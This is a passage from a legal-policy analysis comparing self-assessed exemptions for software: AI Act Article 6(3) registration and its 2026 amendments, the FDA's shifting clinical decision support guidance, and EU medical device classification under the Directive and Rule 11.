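The loss of the country list mainly affects supervision and research. A Portuguese authority can no longer use the entries to identify the exempt systems on sale in Portugal. *The AI Omnibus* (June 2026), a joint position by the civil rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and several of its members and partners, warns that the change will make it hard to track systems across member states. The effect will probably be smaller for software that a provider sells online throughout the EU, since its list might have named all 27 countries.

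An authority can still search the remaining items for intended purposes that sound like ranking or evaluation, and then request the file. Under the 2026 amendments, a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can ask the market surveillance authority to obtain such documents for it. This could help a body that receives several complaints about the same recruitment tool.

Researchers cannot see the file, but they can count how often providers rely on each condition and compare the stated purpose with the product's advertising. If an entry describes document sorting but the company promises a list of the best candidates on its website, a researcher can submit both to the authority in a complaint.

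A rejected job applicant will usually learn much less. The entry does not identify the employers that use the system, so the applicant has to know the product's name already. The Act requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk Annex III system helps make decisions about them, but this duty does not cover exempt systems, so an applicant may never know there is an entry to look up.

The public cannot see the database entries for policing and migration. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these areas can open them. Even they cannot see which condition the provider relies on, because the Act never included that item in this part of the database. An authority that finds an exempt visa tool there must ask for the file to learn why the provider considers it exempt.

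### Whether registration is worth the burden

Providers have a reasonable complaint about registration. The Act exempts their products because they pose little risk of harm, yet still requires providers to list them in a database built for high-risk systems. A small company may worry that customers will misunderstand the listing. It may also pay a lawyer to check a public statement about its legal position, and the Commission's estimate of 2.5 hours leaves little time for that.

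Some critics consider the high-risk rules themselves excessive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real". On that view, a shorter form does little about the requirements that cost companies the most.

EDRi, by contrast, opposed the amending regulation as a whole and urged members of Parliament to vote against it, although it welcomed the decision to keep registration. It argues that without the register, even enforcement authorities might not have known which providers had exempted themselves, and their power to request documents would have been much less useful. EDRi also describes Article 6(3) as a victory for industry lobbyists in the original negotiations, which made it more important for others to see how companies used it.

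EDRi and the data protection authorities seem to have the better argument on registration itself. The cost is small even on pessimistic assumptions, and an authority can't request a file for a product it doesn't know exists. Deleting point 7 is especially hard to justify as a saving. A provider must set out its grounds in its own file anyway, so the deletion spares it little more than writing a short summary of them.

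The register is still a limited safeguard. If a company decides that Annex III does not cover its software, or ignores the duty to register, the software will not be in the register, and authorities will have to find it through complaints, advertising or inspections.

### User assistance and safety components

The amending regulation also added an exclusion to the product route, under which software can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product such as a lift. Article 6(1a) excludes software whose only role is to help users, improve performance or efficiency, automate tasks, add convenience or check quality, as long as safety is not involved. Article 6(1b) reverses the exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

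For example, software might predict which floors people will call a lift from and send empty cabins there. If the software fails, people wait longer, so it is not a safety component. If it also decides when the doors close and a fault could injure someone, Article 6(1b) applies regardless of how the provider describes the software's purpose.

Legislators wanted to keep features that pose no danger out of the high-risk category. The second paragraph is a useful limit because its test includes the consequences of failure as well as the stated purpose. But the provider still makes the first judgement about whether safety is involved. EDRi fears that companies will present systems that affect workers as optimisation or efficiency tools.

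The Act's wording is also slightly inconsistent. Its definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A provider whose optimisation software could damage a building but not injure anyone might argue that Article 6(1a) exempts the software.

A provider that relies on Article 6(1a) does not have to write the assessment or make the register entry that Article 6(3) requires. This matters beyond lifts and appliances, because Annex III also uses the term safety component for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. The provider of a program that schedules pumps in a water network could wrongly conclude that the program only improves efficiency and so falls outside Annex III, and there would be no register entry to help anyone find the mistake.

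The new rule is less useful to makers of medical software. A program that is itself a medical device can be high-risk as a product, so its maker gains nothing by showing that it is not a safety component. But the rule could cover a convenience feature inside a larger device, such as a voice assistant that helps staff find a menu on a scanner.

### Application dates and systems already on sale

The start date of the high-risk rules was moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The Commission had proposed that the rules apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. The data protection authorities questioned whether a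 movable deadline would give companies enough legal certainty, and the legislators chose fixed dates.

The delay also lets more systems avoid the rules for longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system marketed before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before that date can keep selling others of the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but systems used only by private companies have none.

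For software, much will depend on what counts as a significant change. The recital first says that the protection lasts as long as the design remains unchanged, and then that a significant change ends it. Most software receives regular updates that fall between no change and a significant one. Correcting the date format in a CV tool is presumably harmless, but a new model for scoring candidates looks significant. A provider that retrains the same model every month on newer applications could argue either way.

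The data protection authorities objected to protecting existing systems in 2021 and warned in 2026 that a later deadline would let more systems benefit. EDRi points out that providers now have an incentive to bring systems to market before December 2027. A company that sells a candidate-ranking tool to its first private employer in November 2027 could admit that the tool is high-risk and continue to sell the same version to private employers without meeting the requirements, so it would not need the Article 6(3) exemption.

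## The US exclusion for clinical decision support, 1989 to 2026

Makers of medical software already use a self-assessed exemption in US law. It covers some clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. Since 2016, a statutory rule called the device exclusion has kept the software it covers out of the definition of a medical device. The maker decides whether its product qualifies, without having to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But the maker must intend the clinician to be able to review the basis for each recommendation. The AI Act sets no such condition for a provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption.

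The FDA has published four interpretations of the exclusion, in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2026. They differ enough that a program could become a device in 2022 and be largely free of the device rules again in 2026 without any change to its code.

### The draft policy of 1989

The FDA published a draft policy on software in 1987 and restated it in 1989. According to Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, the draft spared four kinds of software from registration, listing and notification before sale:

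- general-purpose products
- programs that licensed practitioners made for use in their own practice
- programs for teaching and non-clinical research
- programs that gave an opportunity for competent human intervention

The last of these covered much of what is now called clinical decision support. A person had to be able to intervene before the software affected anyone's health, for example by using clinical judgment to check and interpret its output. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) quotes the FDA's wording of this condition. If nobody could intervene, the software needed at least a notification to the FDA before sale.

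The draft's only test was whether someone could intervene. A program that warned of high drug doses would have qualified for the exemption if a doctor read the warning before the prescription reached the pharmacy, even if the doctor did not know how the program had calculated the limit. Since the makers of such programs did not have to register or list them, the FDA had no inventory of the software it had exempted.

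Watson and colleagues describe this draft as the FDA's working policy for almost 20 years. The agency formally withdrew it in January 2005. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Data Systems* (2011), a rule on a different kind of software, explains that medical software had become too widespread and varied for a single policy to be practical. The rule also states that regulation should depend mainly on the risk to the patient if a product fails. This differs from the 1989 principle, because a failure can be dangerous even when a competent person had the chance to notice it.

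### The four criteria of 2016

Congress returned to the human reviewer in the 21st Century Cures Act of 13 December 2016. The Act took several kinds of software out of the definition of a device, including some programs for hospital administration and for healthy living. Decision support is excluded only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
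2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that person recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

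The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. Software that marks suspicious spots on a scan is a device even if a radiologist checks every mark, because Congress did not accept human review as a reason to lift the device rules for images and signals.

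The third criterion limits the exclusion to software for professionals, so a program that gives the same advice directly to patients is still a device. The Act also keeps some functions under the device rules regardless of what they show the clinician, including those that meet the legal test for Class III, the highest US risk class.

### What the clinician must be able to review

Under the fourth criterion, the software must give the clinician enough information to review the basis for a recommendation, and the maker must not intend the clinician to rely primarily on that recommendation. The statute does not require clinicians to carry out the review. If doctors at a hospital accept nearly every recommendation without opening the explanation, the maker can still argue that it did not intend this. That argument would be weaker if the maker knew about the habit. Thorogood and colleagues explain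 that under American device law, circumstances known to the maker can be evidence of a product's intended use, as can its labels and advertising.

A doctor may also be able to review the basis for a recommendation without being able to check whether it is right. Knowing that a model used 40 variables, for example, may not be enough to judge the result.

The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that the software or its labelling cover four matters:

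- the intended use, the intended user and the patients it is for
- the input data, with instructions on how to obtain them and what quality they need
- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data

None of this binds the maker, who may enable the review in another way.

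Two examples in the guidance show that exclusion can depend on what a program discloses to the doctor. Both programs use the patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies and produce a ranked list of authorised treatments. One ranks cancer drugs and is excluded. It gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the drugs' warnings. The other ranks treatments for depression and is a device, because the doctor can't get the full reports and doesn't learn which studies match the patient.

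The maker of the depression program could probably take it outside the device rules by adding this material, without changing any of its recommendations. That result is defensible because a doctor who sees the studies may notice that all the participants were much younger than the patient. But the benefit depends on doctors opening the reports during a short appointment. The closest the guidance comes to requesting evidence that they do is a statement that some developers may need to do usability testing.

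In a third example, a machine-learning program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA treats it as a device because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and does not tell the doctor which variables influenced the recommendation. This implies that a trained model could qualify for the exclusion if its maker disclosed those things. Critics cited by Thorogood and colleagues doubt that a regulator can readily tell whether software is explained well enough for a physician to criticise it, or whether its maker intended it to be. They also fear that developers will game the labelling, for example by requiring a physician's supervision, and so shift liability to physicians.

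Even so, the criterion has some force, because a maker that hides the basis for its recommendations loses the exclusion.

### The drafts of 2017 and 2019

The FDA issued its first interpretation of the exclusion, the draft *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software*, in December 2017. In a passage that Thorogood and colleagues quote, the agency wrote that the user "should be able to reach the same recommendation on his or her own". A program that applies a published guideline can meet this test, because the doctor can apply the guideline without the program. A model that finds a faint statistical pattern in thousands of records would usually fail it, even if its maker openly described the training data.

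The draft offered little to software outside the exclusion. It proposed enforcement discretion, a regulator's stated choice not to enforce requirements that legally apply, for some programs used by patients. The law firm Akin Gump notes that the draft did not say whether any professional software outside the exclusion would receive the same treatment. The Health Data Management commentary *FDA extends regulatory reach to low-risk CDS software* objected that the FDA would regulate essentially all decision support unless it met the special requirements of the Cures Act. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency received dozens of comments from trade and professional associations, health care providers and others.

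The second draft, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019), responded by using the international regulators' categories to take risk into account. According to Akin Gump, the FDA planned to focus on software that informs care for serious or critical conditions when the professional is not meant to evaluate the basis for its recommendations. The FDA would not actively regulate low-risk products, according to the law firm AGG (2019).

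This created a middle category between excluded software and devices under active oversight. A program that recommends an allergy tablet without giving reasons fails the fourth criterion and is legally a device, but the FDA would probably have left it alone because a mistake would rarely do much harm. The FDA would have actively overseen a program for stroke patients that also gave no reasons.

### The stricter guidance of 2022

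In its final guidance of September 2022, the FDA dropped the middle category and the international risk categories, as Reagan and Bassett describe in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Technology*. It also interpreted the third criterion much more narrowly. Software could offer support or recommendations, but it failed the criterion if it gave a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive.

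The FDA counted a risk score or risk probability for a particular disease as a specific output, along with a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes both statements and another that made software a device if it gave one selected answer instead of a list of options. Software for time-critical decisions also failed the third criterion. Because a product has to meet all four criteria, a maker could not qualify such software for the exclusion by explaining its reasoning more fully.

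Automation bias was a large part of the FDA's reasoning. The agency was concerned that clinicians would over-rely more on a single answer than on a list, and that in urgent situations they would not have time to consider other information. On this view, a program that gives one answer may in practice direct the decision, even if it is labeled as support.

The law firm McDermott warned in *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* that the change would bring many products previously classed as non-devices under the FDA's oversight. According to an article on the website of the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the regulatory status of some predictive tools had been unclear, including sepsis alarms that the medical-records companies Epic and Cerner already supplied without FDA clearance.

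The rule on single answers seemed to require makers to provide a list of treatments even when a patient's condition had only one sensible treatment. The law firm Covington points out that this made it hard to satisfy the FDA and follow good clinical practice at the same time. A list that includes poor alternatives might be more dangerous than the single right answer.

### The revision of January 2026

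The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger call this unusual for changes that were more than minor. The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency reissued the text on 29 January with a small correction. People can comment on it at any time, but the FDA need not act on comments until it next revises the document.

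The most important change concerns software that recommends a single option. The FDA still holds that software fails the third criterion if it provides a specific output or directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Such software is still legally a device. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a client alert from the law firm Cooley, goes further than the guidance by saying that software with a singular recommendation "can be considered non-device".

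The guidance pairs examples of software that would benefit from the exclusion with similar products that would not. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides for an FDA webinar in March 2026, adds which criterion each of the products that would not benefit fails.

| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA still oversees | Criterion failed |
|---|---|---|
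| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours | 4 |
| The same prediction | Also uses gene variants without established relevance | 1 and 2 |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose infection | 1 |
| Selects a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Selects one for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |
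| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements | 4 |

The guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate", as Covington and The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) both point out, and the guidance's examples don't help much. Doctors can often choose among several antibiotics for the same infection, yet the antibiotic example doesn't require the program to establish that only one is appropriate. A risk score isn't an option. The webinar slides refer instead to one clinically appropriate "output", which can include a risk score, but then the condition hardly restricts risk scores, because a program normally gives one score per patient for each disease.

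The agency relaxed some other points by changing its interpretation. It deleted the 2022 sentence that treated every risk score as a specific output, but did not say that scores can satisfy the third criterion. It clarified that occasional measurements, such as blood pressure at separate appointments, generally do not form a "pattern". Information can now count as medical information even if clinicians don't usually discuss it, provided well-accepted sources support its relevance. Makers can describe their methods at a level of detail that suits the user, and the FDA advises them to avoid information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to help companies with complex or proprietary algorithms.

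Much of the 2022 policy remains in place. Software is still a device if it analyses images or signals, advises patients, or raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke. The guidance does not explain how newer AI products, such as chatbots for clinicians, could meet the criteria. It mentions AI only as one of several methods that a maker might summarise for users.

The FDA moved time-critical use from the third criterion to the fourth. In its view, software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the recommendation. The correction of 29 January deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion. Several examples at the end still list such products as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", but failing either one makes them devices.

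It is still unclear where time-critical use begins. The guidance treats a prediction for the next 24 hours as time-critical, but not an estimate for 90 days after a transplant. Software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate also counts as time-critical, but the guidance does not say how far ahead that software predicts. A maker whose program predicts two weeks ahead therefore cannot tell from these examples whether its use is time-critical.

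The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion, and it says the bias increases in urgent situations. But it dropped the 2022 statement about single answers and lists without giving evidence that single answers are safer than it had thought. The level of automation still matters under the fourth criterion, although none of the guidance's examples fails because of automation alone.

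### One program under three texts

Suppose a program reads a patient's age, smoking status, blood pressure and cholesterol from the medical record. It displays an 18% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years and recommends one named statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The doctor can also see which guideline the recommendation is based on, how the patient's data match that guideline and which data are missing.

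Under the 2019 draft, the maker would have had a good case for the exclusion, because the doctor could review the guideline and the match. The FDA might have objected that naming one drug does more than inform the doctor. If the doctor had been unable to see the reasons for the recommendation, the program would have been a device, and the FDA would have actively overseen it because a heart attack or stroke is at least a serious condition.

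Under the 2022 guidance, the program was a device for two reasons: it gave a percentage, and it gave only one drug. To qualify for the exclusion, the maker would have had to remove the percentage and list several drugs. But doctors commonly use such a percentage to decide whether a statin is worthwhile, so removing it would have removed part of the basis they are meant to review under the fourth criterion.

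Under the 2026 guidance, the risk score closely resembles the FDA's example, so the maker can expect the agency to exercise enforcement discretion. The drug recommendation is less certain because several statins may suit the same patient. Read literally, the guidance does not extend enforcement discretion to that case, though the antibiotic example suggests that the FDA may be more generous. The maker could remove most of this doubt by ranking three statins, because a prioritised list meets the third criterion, but a busy doctor might choose the first drug as readily as a single recommendation.

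| Version of the program | 2019 draft | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year score and one drug, reasons shown | Probably excluded | Device | Device, but probably not enforced |
| The same, reasons hidden | Device under active oversight | Device | Device |
| Ranked list of drugs and no score, reasons shown | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

If the maker changed the program to predict 24 hours ahead instead of ten years, it would be a device under both the 2022 and the 2026 guidance. If it analysed the patient's heart trace, it would be a device under every version, because Congress wrote that limit into the statute.

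### Whether the 2022 guidance went beyond the statute

McCarty (2026) wrote in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the 2022 guidance "set a dismal record for pushback". The main legal complaint, which Cooley (2023) made soon after publication, was that the FDA had added conditions that Congress did not enact. The third criterion refers to "supporting or providing recommendations" and does not mention risk scores, lists or urgency. According to Covington, the FDA appeared to put significant weight on the plural "recommendations", which many believed went beyond what Congress intended. The insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy objected to the guidance in April 2024.

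The former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and others argued that developers might deliberately limit what their products can do to avoid costly regulation, and that medicine would then lose useful applications of generative AI, according to a summary in The National Law Review. The maker of the statin program, for example, could have avoided the device rules by withholding a useful number from the doctor.

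Critics also attacked the FDA's evidence for its statements on automation bias. In both 2022 and 2026, the agency cited only one article, published in 2004 by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Cooley notes that the article predates widespread smartphone use and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work.

The industry can also argue from the structure of the Cures Act. Congress expected that some excluded software might prove dangerous, so it provided a procedure, with public comment, for bringing that software back under the device rules. In 2022 the FDA used a guidance document to reinterpret the third criterion, which had a similar result for whole groups of products.

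The reply to these objections is that, under the fourth criterion, Congress excluded software only if the maker does not intend the clinician to rely primarily on it, so the FDA has to consider when clinicians are likely to do that. Time is relevant because a doctor who has two minutes to treat a suspected stroke can't read the studies behind a recommendation, so a link to them does not enable a useful review. The single 2004 article is weak support for such an important policy, but later experiments with clinicians have also found that wrong advice misleads some of them.

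There is also a safety argument for regulating risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has at times been too conservative about low-risk software, but they warn that scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. They also question whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of safety. A doctor can see that a program used blood pressure and smoking status, but only a study that follows patients can show whether those with an 18% score have heart attacks and strokes at that rate. Although the guidance recommends that makers describe their validation studies, under the exclusion no regulator checks the studies before the software is sold.

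The objection therefore seems strong for single recommendations and weak for urgent decisions. A doctor with enough time can review one well-explained recommendation at least as easily as five, and nothing in the third criterion clearly requires a list. The 2026 revision partly reflects this by relaxing the treatment of single recommendations and placing urgency under the criterion on review. Risk scores are harder to judge, because the statutory test is whether the clinician can review their basis, while the danger is that they are inaccurate.

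### Checks on the maker's judgement

A maker that considers its software excluded does not have to tell the FDA. As the FDA set out in 2011, the general controls that US law applies to devices include registration, listing, adverse event reporting and quality system rules. Excluded software is not a device, so these controls do not apply to it and there is no public register of excluded products. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA does not ask makers to keep a written assessment either, so it has to learn about a doubtful product from advertising, complaints, competitors or the maker itself. By contrast, a provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption will have to register its system and document its assessment.

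The government can bring an excluded function back under the device rules. To do so, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must issue a final order, after notification and a comment period, finding that the function would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", as the FDA explains in a footnote. This standard is demanding, and the exclusion makes the evidence needed to meet it hard to collect. A device maker must report to the FDA when its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, but the maker of an excluded program has no such duty. A doctor may also blame their own judgement for the harm and never mention the software.

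The FDA can act faster against software that it merely tolerates. A program that names the only appropriate drug is still a device, so the FDA could start enforcing the rules against it by changing its policy. Gonzalez and Newberger see this flexibility as one effect of using enforcement discretion instead of a broader reading of the third criterion. It also leaves a company that builds its business on software giving a single recommendation less secure, because the company depends on a policy that the FDA introduced without consultation and could reverse in the same way.

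The Cures Act provides some oversight of excluded software as a whole by requiring the Department of Health and Human Services to publish a report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded functions, with input from outside experts. These reports can collect published studies and known incidents. But without a register or mandatory incident reports, the department knows neither the number of products nor the number of errors, so it cannot calculate how often excluded software contributes to harm.

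The FDA can send a warning letter if it believes a company has misjudged its product's status. It sent one to WHOOP, whose wearable estimates blood pressure. WHOOP relied on the separate exclusion for wellness products, but it too claimed a purpose that would keep its product outside the device rules. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the FDA answered that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the product was a device even if WHOOP tied it to wellness. On 6 January 2026, the same day as the decision support revision, the agency published new wellness guidance that accepts some products of this kind. A warning letter can correct one company's assessment, but it gives other makers little certainty if the FDA soon changes its view.

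Asking the FDA in advance can also put a company at a disadvantage. In Gonzalez and Newberger's experience, smaller firms asked the agency about wellness products similar to those of large technology companies, and the FDA told them their products were devices. Meanwhile, the large companies had sold watches with heart rate monitors for years without regulation.

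## Medical software in Europe: from self-declared Class I to Rule 11

European device law, unlike American law, has no exclusion for software whose recommendations a clinician can review. In the EU, a program that helps a doctor treat a particular patient is usually a medical device, so its maker has most to gain from a low risk class. If the product is in Class I, the maker alone declares that it meets the law, and no notified body examines it. Until 2021, companies sold much of Europe's diagnostic and advisory software this way. A new regulation then moved most of that software into higher classes, but older products could keep their Class I status for years. The European Commission now wants to move some software back to lower classes.

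### Class I under the 1993 Directive

The Medical Devices Directive of 1993 sorted devices into four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III) according to the manufacturer's stated purpose. Its classification rules dealt mostly with physical equipment. A powered device was in Class I unless a rule placed it higher, for example because it delivered energy to the body or directly monitored a vital process such as breathing.

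The Directive counted stand-alone software as a powered device. A program that asked patients about their symptoms and suggested diagnoses was normally in Class I, because it delivered no energy and measured nothing. This classification did not reflect the main danger of such a program, which is that someone acts on wrong advice.

The maker of a Class I program compiled a technical file, signed a declaration of conformity, registered with a national authority and put the CE mark on the product. A product that a notified body had examined carried the same mark, but with a four-digit number beside it. Taylor Wessing's *Zur Risikoklassifizierung von Gesundheitsapps* (2024) explains that the procedure still exists under the current Medical Device Regulation.

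### The Snitem judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) settled whether software that only helps a doctor to prescribe can be a medical device. The case began with a 2014 French decree which, from January 2015, required all software that helped doctors prescribe drugs to be certified by an accredited body. To be certified, a program had to meet minimum security requirements, contain no advertising, let doctors prescribe drugs by their generic names and disclose who had funded its development.

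Philips France sold one such program, Intellispace Critical Care and Anesthesia (Mondaq, *Advocate General Endorses MEDDEV Guidance on Classification of Software Programmes*). It used the patient's data to detect side effects, drug interactions and excessive doses (Agence Europe, *Advocate General says medical prescription assistance software are medical devices*). Philips and Snitem, the French association of medical technology companies, asked France's highest administrative court to annul the decree. They argued that at least some prescribing software was a medical device with a CE mark, and that EU law forbids member states from obstructing the sale of such devices. The French government replied that the Philips program did not meet the definition of a medical device (Arnold & Porter, *Advocate General Endorses MEDDEV Guidance on Classification of Software Programmes*, 2017).

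In this case, then, the maker insisted that its assistive software was a medical device, because that status would spare it the French certificate.

The French court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which first considered the software's purpose. The manufacturer must intend the program for a specifically medical purpose; it is not enough that a hospital uses it. A program has such a purpose if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and automatically looks for contraindications, interactions and overdoses. Programs that only archive, collect or transmit data do not qualify, nor do those that only name the generic version of a drug or show the contraindications from the drug maker's leaflet.

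The Court then held that software does not have to act in or on the human body to count as a device. Legislators had defined devices by their purpose, and requiring a direct effect on the body would have excluded much of the software they had expressly added to the definition in 2007.

Under this reasoning, it doesn't matter that a doctor reads the warning and decides what to prescribe. American law could exclude the same program if the program showed the doctor the basis for each warning.

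The judgment applies to functions, not to whole products. If a hospital package combines a dose checker with an appointment calendar, only the dose checker needs a CE mark, and the manufacturer has to identify the boundary between the two.

The Court was not asked to decide the program's class, but the industry's victory removed the only outside check on any prescribing program in Class I. The French certificate had required someone other than the maker to look at the software, though it was no substitute for a review by a notified body, since it dealt with prices and advertising as well as safety.

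### Rule 11 line by line

The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and applied from 26 May 2021, gave software its own classification rule, Rule 11. The first part of Rule 11, which the consultancy Johner Institute reproduces, puts software in Class IIa or higher if people use its information to decide on a diagnosis or treatment.

Rule 11 works in nearly the opposite way to the AI Act exemption. A provider of recruitment software may hope to avoid stricter rules because a person makes the decision, whereas medical software moves up to at least Class IIa because a person uses its information to make a decision. The exact class depends on how badly that decision could harm the patient.

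| What the software does | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Suggests a cream for mild eczema |
| The same, if the decision may cause death or irreversible deterioration | III | Reads brain scans to guide emergency stroke treatment |
| The same, if the decision may cause serious deterioration or surgery | IIb | Scores answers about mood to help diagnose depression |
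| Monitors physiological processes | IIa | Tracks a patient's breathing rate at home |
| Monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb | Follows oxygen levels in intensive care |
| Anything else | I | Estimates fertile days for a couple who want a child |

The last example shows that classification still depends heavily on the stated purpose. If the maker sells the same calculation as contraception, a separate rule puts it in Class IIb, as the trade association COCIR notes in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026).

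The words "may cause" set no minimum probability. A literal reading would put the hospital dose program in Class III whenever an overdose of the drug could kill, even if a doctor and a pharmacist check each prescription. In their guidance, the EU's device authorities soften this by considering whether the software informs or drives treatment. But COCIR says that both descriptions usually led to review by a notified body, so makers gained little by describing their software as informing treatment.

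The law firm Gleiss Lutz concludes in *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* that virtually no software is in Class I under the current rule. A maker that wants to keep its software in Class I has to argue that nobody uses the output for a medical decision. It can also cite the Snitem judgment to argue that the program only stores or transmits data and is therefore not a medical device.

### The extensions for older Class I products

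Under the Regulation as adopted, companies had until May 2020 to get a notified body to certify self-declared software that Rule 11 moved to a higher class, or stop selling it. The EU then extended this deadline twice.

| Legal change | Last date of sale for such software |
|---|---|
| Regulation as adopted in 2017 | 26 May 2020 |
| Correction of December 2019 | 26 May 2024 |
| Amendment of March 2023 | 31 December 2028 |

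In April 2020 the EU also postponed the whole Regulation by a year because of the pandemic. This gave companies until 26 May 2021 to sign a Class I declaration under the old Directive and so qualify for the later deadlines.

The European Commission attributes the delays to the stricter requirements, the limited capacity of notified bodies and unprepared manufacturers. It feared that hospitals would lose critical devices. A French Senate report also links the postponement to a proven risk of shortages. In 2022 a committee of the European Parliament called a delay inevitable but wanted its length to depend on a device's risk class, according to Citeline's *European Parliament Calls For Risk-Related Extensions Under MDR And IVDR*.

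The 2023 amendment extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for most certified Class III devices and to the end of 2028 for former Class I products, whatever their new class. Stroke software that no notified body had ever examined could therefore stay on sale a year longer than a heart valve that a notified body had certified under the old rules.

To qualify for the extension, the maker had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by September 2024. The maker must also follow the new rules on monitoring products after sale, and may not significantly change the product's design or purpose. The limit on changes stops a company from turning an old symptom checker into a new product under its old declaration, but it also discourages improvements, because a maker that has a better model ready may keep selling the worse one until its certificate arrives.

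### Symptom checkers and missing counts

Symptom checkers are the best-known software in this group. The British company Babylon Health sold its symptom checker as a Class I device. A hospital doctor publicly posted cases in which he believed it had missed signs of serious illness, such as a heart attack, and Babylon disputed his criticism. His cases show why an independent examination would have been useful, though they can't provide an error rate because he chose them himself.

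The Directive's rules usually put symptom checkers in Class I, so that status does not prove that a maker broke the rules. Under-classification in the strict sense began in 2021, when companies could still declare new products as Class I even though Rule 11 put them in a higher class.

The number of such products is hard to establish. Makers of Class I devices registered with national authorities, and for most of this period the EU had no complete public database that researchers could search for symptom checkers. A count of products that moved from Class I to Class IIa would also mix products that were correctly classified under the old law with products whose makers had chosen too low a class.

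### The Hamburg ruling on a skin app

The clearest court case on under-classification comes from Germany. *Telemedicine software under scrutiny*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes a remote dermatology app that first carried a CE mark as a Class I device. Patients photographed their skin, and a doctor assessed the images later. *Derma-Rechtsstreit*, by the news site DocCheck, identifies the company as Dermanostic.

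A competitor, rather than a regulator, challenged the classification and asked for an interim injunction to stop the company offering the app for its stated purpose without certification in Class IIa or above. Under German law, selling a device without the proper conformity assessment may be unfair competition. The lawyer Daniel Tietjen covered this subject in a seminar, *Unfair competition law consequences of inaccurate risk classification of medical devices* (2025).

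The lower court had reached differing decisions, according to CMS's *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*, but on 20 June 2024 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg sided with the competitor. The app's stated purpose was to examine skin changes by recording, storing, displaying and transmitting images. Digitalzentrum Chemnitz's *KI in der Medizin*, a guide for businesses, uses the case to explain that software is at least Class IIa if the information it provides can influence a doctor's decision, even if it makes no final diagnosis.

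The Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung (2024), a German association of digital health companies, criticizes the ruling. It objects that doctors have long used paper questionnaires when making a diagnosis, and it fears much higher hurdles for collecting the same answers digitally. It also complains that the court did not consider whether the app was a medical device at all.

That last objection is strong, because the Court of Justice said in Snitem that software which only collects and transmits data is not a device, and much of the Hamburg app's stated purpose consisted of such tasks. But the company had itself CE-marked the app as a medical device and described its purpose as examining skin, so it could hardly deny that doctors used the images to make diagnoses.

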